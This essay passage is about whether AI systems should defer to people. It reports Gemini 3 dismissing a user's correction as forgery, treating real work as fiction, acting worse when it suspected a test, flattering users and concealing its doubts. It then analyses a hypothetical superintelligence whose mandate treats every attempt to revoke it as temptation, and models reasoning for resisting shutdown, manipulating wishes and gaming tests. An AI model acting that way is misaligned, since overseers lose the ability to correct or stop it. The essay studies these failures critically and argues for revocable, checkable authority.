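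A clearer example of a model dismissing a correction comes from November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to it and told it the year was 2025. In a post quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, he says that it refused to believe him and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and pictures, it accused him of faking them with AI and pointed to tiny details as "dead giveaways". Then he noticed he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and accepted that he had been right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that it apologised.

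Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with outdated instructions, and he told the story because it amused him. Still, the model's reasoning was close to self-sealing, because it treated each new piece of proof as another part of the trick. The model had some reason for doubt, since Karpathy had chosen all the evidence himself and a forger could have produced it. The search tool gave the model a source that Karpathy did not control.

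But the model should have leaned towards believing him from the start. Its training data ended in 2024, and people can only use a model after its training ends. Someone who tells such a model that it is 2025 is therefore quite likely to be right.

The same review cites a user who said that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his coding sessions, and sometimes doubted its search results as well. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked the model to edit her work, its reasoning treated her nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". She also reports that it often estimated a more than 99% chance that it was in a simulated environment.

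Nobody outside Google can be sure of the cause. Blair suspects that the developers trained the model on so many tests that it came to expect them everywhere. A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present* wonders whether it was a side effect of teaching the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. The commenter thinks, but isn't sure, that such attacks involve getting a model to accept strange claims about its situation. If that is the cause, training the model to expect deception made it worse at recognising a surprising truth. The same could happen to a superintelligence instructed in its mandate to expect temptation.

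A model that thinks its situation is unreal may also behave worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes took more undesirable actions when it reasoned that a setting was contrived. It often treated the setting as a puzzle it was supposed to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation in which nothing had consequences. The settings really were tests, so no one was harmed. But a model that mistakes a real newsletter for fiction could make the same mistake about a real company's files.

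### Giving way to a mistaken user

Gemini 3 also had the opposite fault. The review that quotes Karpathy criticises its "willingness to glaze [flatter] or reverse itself" and says that it often gave the answer the user seemed to want. But Anca Dragan, who helped to write *The Off-Switch Game* and now works on safety at Google DeepMind, said her favourite thing about the model was that it told her what she needed to hear. She was promoting her employer's product, but at least one independent user also said that it would tell people they were wrong.

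A model that always gives way to users' objections can do more harm than one that never does. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its users object to eight of the ten wrong answers and, mistakenly, to 18 of the 90 right ones. If the model reverses itself every time, it corrects eight answers and spoils 18, leaving 20 wrong answers instead of ten. It would do better to recheck its answer whenever a user objects.

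A model can obey an order to stop without agreeing with it. It can halt the task and tell the user that it thinks she is making a mistake, and she can then reconsider while nothing irreversible is happening. If the model changes its stated opinion to please her, she loses that warning.

She also loses it if the model complies without disclosing its doubts. Gemini gave Blair the edits she wanted without mentioning that it had classed her newsletter as fiction. She found out only because Google let her read a summary of the model's reasoning.

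## A superintelligence told to expect attempts to revoke its authority

People who had put a superintelligence in charge of their government could not end an argument with it by closing a window, as someone arguing with a chatbot about the date can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system like this a *sovereign*. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post on a chapter of his book, quotes his description of it as having an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world". He contrasts it with a *genie*, which carries out one command and then waits for the next. People can stop a genie by giving it no more commands, but to stop a sovereign they have to withdraw its authority, and it has to accept that they have done so.

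*From Superinelligence*, a set of notes on the book, mentions that a sovereign's sponsors might preview and ratify its plans. This would help prevent a bad start. But sponsors who approve a plan can't know what they or their children will think of it decades later.

### How the authority becomes permanent

If the mandate tells the superintelligence to expect attempts at revocation and treat them as temptation, its authority becomes permanent in five steps:

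1. The authors of the mandate predict that the people will one day be tempted to revoke it.
2. People who give in to the temptation will say that they have thought carefully and want their authority back. People who really have thought carefully will say the same.
3. The superintelligence therefore classes every attempt at revocation as temptation.
4. Under the mandate, a revocation that comes from temptation has no effect.
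5. So nothing the people do can end its authority.

The first two steps may well be true, but step 3 means that nothing people say can count against the argument. If tempted people and thoughtful people say the same things, the superintelligence would need other evidence to tell them apart. Instead it assumes the answer, since it can take silence as continued consent and any objection as the temptation it was told to expect. Amending the mandate wouldn't help either, because an amendment would withdraw some of the superintelligence's authority and could be dismissed the same way.

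A defender could reply that step 3 is an order and needs no evidence, just as Ulysses's crew did not have to work out whether he had lost his mind before they ignored him. But the crew knew where the Sirens were and could untie him once the ship had passed. This mandate doesn't specify how to tell when the danger has begun or ended.

### The same result without the instruction

A superintelligence might stop listening to people even if nobody had told it to. As in the off-switch game, a machine that can learn what people want by watching them may eventually have no reason to defer to their orders. AI researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation.

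Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine thinks people want one of three things, each equally likely. Achieving the right one is worth 10, and the others are worth 0. If people switched the machine off and acted on their own, they would achieve 6. If the machine picks one now, it can expect only 3.3, so it would do better to let them switch it off. But if it stays on, watches until it knows which of the three they want, and then acts, it can expect 10. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still unsure.

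This works out well if the right answer is one of the three. If people want a fourth thing, the machine will become sure of a wrong answer and achieve nothing, after overruling people who would have achieved 6. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is and willing to learn, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

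People outside a machine may not be able to tell whether it has really worked out what they want. So although some would accept, perhaps rightly, that a machine which has done so no longer needs their corrections, deleting the instruction about temptation is not enough to keep a mandate revocable.

### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

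Yudkowsky saw how people could abuse this reasoning. He wrote that between human beings, if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles it. He also criticised AI plans with no emergency exit in case the programmers chose the wrong goals. His own plan had one: "If we scream, the rules change". The AI would need less agreement among people to prevent something than to make something happen. If it found their wishes too chaotic to work out, it would call a programmer or shut down.

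However, the exit depends on people's extrapolated wishes. The AI would give an actual vote some weight, but it could give more to its forecast that the voters would regret it. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds the condition that people "had better self-control". People with better self-control would not revoke a mandate out of panic or impatience, so the AI could discount a revocation that it attributed to either, and the AI itself would decide whether that was the cause.

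Yudkowsky calls it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, because the objector may be "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer". This is close to Freud's account of resistance. But Yudkowsky also says that the extrapolation may be wrong, that it has no moral authority, and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind. People could still disagree with the AI under his plan, but that might not stop it.

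He did allow for a check before the AI started. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, since "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". But he thought that at some point the programmers would have to set the AI irrevocably in motion. He also guessed that its successor might bind humanity to a bill of rights "even if we change our minds later".

### Five points of comparison

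The comparison between such a mandate and a psychiatric diagnosis is an inference, and not one that Yudkowsky draws.

| | Independent marker | Who decides | Can someone else review it? | Does release require agreement? | Does sincerity help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke patient who denies his paralysis | The limp arm | A neurologist | Yes, anyone can watch him try to move it | No | No, but moving the arm would |
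| Soviet dissident | Usually none | Psychiatrists chosen by the state | On paper, twice a year | Usually, and he often had to renounce his views too | No, and it could prolong his stay |
| Patient refusing treatment in Ontario | Sometimes, such as a belief that others can check | His doctor | Yes, a board and then the courts | No, he may reject the diagnosis | Sometimes, if his answers show that he can weigh the decision |
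| Woman with a well-written self-binding directive | Signs she named herself, such as lost sleep | Clinicians and a judge | Yes, and she can withdraw it when well | No | Somewhat, but the signs matter more |
| People who try to revoke the mandate | None, because the attempt itself is the sign | The superintelligence | No | Agreement doesn't release them | No |

The mandate most resembles the Soviet cases. It would be gentler if the superintelligence treated people kindly and never punished anyone for objecting, as it might. But it is harder to escape. A Soviet dissident could sometimes get out by making a vague concession, as Grigorenko did in 1965, while pretending to agree under the mandate leaves the superintelligence's authority unchanged.

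Soviet dissidents could also hope for a review by foreign doctors, whom their own hospitals did not control. If a superintelligence governed everyone, no one outside its control would be left to ask. Any human reviewers might defer to a system far cleverer than they are, as provincial doctors deferred to the Serbsky Institute.

### The people agreed beforehand

If the people themselves asked the superintelligence to ignore their attempts to revoke its authority, nobody under the mandate is in quite the position of a Soviet dissident. This is the best reason to reject the comparison. A woman whose doctors follow her own directive can't fairly call it persecution, and the same might be true of a whole people.

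But consent shows only what people wanted when they gave it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have recovered and want a burger. The assistant can't tell which from her first request.

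Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing wishes an AI should serve, and find serious problems with all of them. They suggest that their model could extend to the changing wishes of a whole society. Six of the rules would apply to a mandate roughly as follows:

| Whose wishes the system serves | What happens to a revocation | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
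| The people as they were when they granted the mandate | The system overrides it | It blocks legitimate changes of mind |
| The people as they are at each moment | The system obeys | It can gain by changing people until they no longer want to revoke |
| The people as they end up | The system obeys if it expects them to approve afterwards | It has even more reason to change them |
| The people as they would have been without the system | The system has to guess | Nobody can observe those people, and any improvement due to the system is lost |
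| An ideal version of the people, as in extrapolated volition | The system obeys if the ideal version would revoke | Someone has to choose the ideal |
| Every version of the people, so that it acts only if all of them prefer this to its doing nothing | The question may never arise | It may hardly ever be able to act |

The mandate follows the first rule. Carroll and colleagues show that following that rule can lock people into the wishes they happened to start with. The system would even have a reason to push someone back toward those wishes if he drifted from them on his own.

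Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the last rule would often lead the system to do nothing. They would let an AI influence people within limits, one of which is that a person looking back afterward must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. This resembles Stone's "thank you" theory and has the same weakness, since the AI may have shaped the person who approves. They also want a limit on manipulation, but they acknowledge that an AI can't observe preferences directly and must infer them from what people say and do.

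Consent to the mandate also weakens over time. If voters had to be 18 to approve it, fifty years later nobody under 68 would have voted on it. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have "a veto over the future", and imagines how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified that the federal government had abolished slavery. If they had left behind a superintelligence ordered to treat changes to their laws as temptation, it would have treated abolition that way.

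### It might really be able to tell

A superintelligence might know far more about why people want to revoke its mandate than a doctor can learn about a patient from an hour's meeting and a few questionnaires. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, that the stated reason is a rationalisation, and that a calmer Fred would be horrified. That would be an independent marker, because the AI would have found it without treating Fred's protests as evidence against him.

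But if the superintelligence can do this, it doesn't need the instruction. It could let considered revocations succeed and block only the others. An order to classify every revocation as temptation makes its insight into people useless, because it must reach the same answer whatever it finds.

There are also limits to what it could find. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a machine that can already predict everything a person will do. To learn what the person wants, the machine has to separate their wishes from how they act on them, and it can't do that from their behaviour alone. Suppose a people votes to revoke a superintelligence's mandate. Their votes would be the same whether they wanted their authority back and voted accordingly, or wanted the superintelligence to stay and reliably voted against their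 own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the machine can't reject the absurd-sounding second explanation as too complicated, because an explanation with the opposite wishes can be about as simple as the sensible one. The machine needs some assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, and observation can't supply them. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, and a superintelligence could adopt them. A brain scan might also rule out some explanations. But someone would still have to decide whether, for example, anger at an injustice is a temptation or a good reason to revoke the machine's authority.

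Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he comes to want more. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she feels energetic and is glad to be nudged. Most people would probably say that the AI should leave Bob alone, and many would say that it should nudge Diana. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical, including the scores for each action, so a rule that looks only at how people's wishes change and how strongly they hold them must treat Bob and Diana alike.

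The same difficulty would arise if people who used to support the superintelligence's mandate now wanted to revoke it. A demagogue may have misled them, or they may have learned something true. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes between changes in moral views that an AI should follow and changes it might ignore, and concludes that one has to understand what caused the change. Other people can investigate causes such as a forged document or a threat.

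### Some revocations would be mistakes

People do panic and follow demagogues. A superintelligence that gave in to every angry majority might abandon people in the middle of an epidemic. The people who wrote the mandate were right to worry about this.

An attempt at revocation can still be good evidence that something is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mandate has a 10% chance of going badly wrong in any given decade, and that the people try to revoke it in 90% of the decades when it has gone wrong and in 30% of the others. When they try, the chance that it has gone wrong rises from 10% to 25%. Three in four attempts are mistakes, but the superintelligence should still obey if living under a failed mandate does more than three times as much harm as a mistaken revocation.

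People who regret revoking a superintelligence's authority can often grant it again, but they have no such remedy if its mandate fails and they can't revoke it. If the superintelligence is all that keeps a reactor from melting down, though, a mistaken revocation could do irreversible harm. That is a good reason to phase out its control of the reactor slowly, but a much weaker reason to let it keep control of everything else.

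### Checking its accuracy from outside

A superintelligence might report that it is 90% accurate at recognising temptation, but that figure could mean very little. If 90 out of 100 attempts at revocation come from temptation, a system that attributes every attempt to temptation is right in 90 cases and misses all ten considered ones. Outsiders need to know how many considered revocations the system recognises, and someone other than the system has to establish which those are.

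They could start with small powers. Suppose 100 towns ask to take back control of their water supply. The superintelligence makes a sealed prediction of which towns will regret it, and officials then draw lots to choose 50 that may go ahead regardless of the prediction. Five years later, independent interviewers ask the residents whether they regret it.

This would be much better than taking the system's word, but it could still mislead. The superintelligence could make its predictions come true by letting the water go bad. Even if it judged honestly when only a water supply was at stake, it might not do so when its whole authority was. A system that recognised the experiment as a test could behave well until the test was over.

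Outsiders could also ask for its reasons, as appeal judges do with a review board. Yudkowsky opposed this for his own design. He guessed that an AI that argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt them, because they should work out their own philosophy. He may be right about philosophy, but if a superintelligence has just overruled a vote, the people need to see its reasons to find out whether it counted the vote itself as evidence of temptation.

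### Two versions of one clause

The authors of a mandate could write their fear of temptation into it in different ways. The simplest is a *wish clause*, which applies as soon as people want to revoke:

> If the people come to wish to withdraw this authority, the superintelligence shall treat the wish as temptation and continue to govern.

An *evidence clause* names signs that someone else can look for:

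> A majority vote to withdraw this authority takes effect after 60 days. Within that time, a court may order one more vote, to be held within 120 days, if it finds that knowingly false statements of fact reached most voters or that someone altered the count. The superintelligence may give evidence but has no part in choosing the judges. The court must publish its reasons and may not treat the wish to withdraw as a sign of deception. The result of that second vote is final.

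Suppose that in the twentieth year a newspaper publishes records showing that the superintelligence hid the failure of a vaccine, and 58% then vote to revoke its authority. Under the wish clause, the superintelligence can ignore the vote without checking whether the records are genuine. Under the evidence clause, its authority ends on the sixtieth day if the records are genuine. If a politician forged them, the court can publish evidence of the forgery and order another vote. If 55% still vote to revoke after reading that evidence, the authority ends, even if they are mistaken.

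Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all votes to revoke result from deception and half from reflection. The court finds deception in 60% of the votes that result from it and wrongly finds it in 5% of the others. When the court finds deception, the chance that voters really were deceived is about 92%. When it doesn't, the chance is still about 30%, so some votes based on lies will succeed. But the court delays only one considered revocation in twenty, by a few months, whereas the wish clause blocks all of them permanently.

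### What the evidence clause misses

People can panic without anyone lying to them. They may give up on a sound policy because it is slow, or follow a demagogue who sincerely believes what he says. The evidence clause allows all these revocations. A longer waiting period could give people time to calm down, but every extra month would also prolong a mandate that has really failed.

The clause also applies only after a vote to revoke, so it doesn't protect people whom the superintelligence has deceived into keeping its mandate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies chatbots' replies by whether they distort the user's judgement, for instance by giving confident moral verdicts that the user adopts without thinking them through. A court could examine the superintelligence's conversations with voters in the same way, and the clause could also let the court order a new vote after a decision to keep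 the mandate.

Slow influence would be harder to catch. In the example of Bob, the AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time it shows him another, because by then he wants to see them. By the third time, it has done better than if it had left him alone. A superintelligence that aimed to satisfy people could similarly accept a few years of complaints to produce a generation that never thought of revoking its mandate. A court would have no false statement to find, and regular votes on the mandate would only show that people were content. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can shape what people want, the more they need ways to contest and reverse its actions, as well as measures of well-being that don't depend on their choices. Such measures might reveal that people were getting sicker or lonelier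 while saying they were satisfied.

Proof is another weak point, because a superintelligence might be able to forge documents without any human investigator detecting it, including some that seemed to show its opponents had lied. The limit of one further vote stops it from delaying a revocation for ever only if people can count that vote without its help.

After decades of relying on the superintelligence, people might also have nobody left who could run the hospitals or the power grid. They would then have the right to revoke the mandate but no safe way to do it. To prevent this, they would have to keep training people for work the superintelligence did better, which would be expensive and look pointless as long as everything went well.

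Finally, the clause works only if the superintelligence obeys it. If a programming error has changed how it interprets its mandate, the court could rule that its authority has ended but be unable to enforce the ruling. To enforce it, the people would need an off switch that works regardless of what the superintelligence has concluded about them, and they would have to build and test it before granting the mandate.
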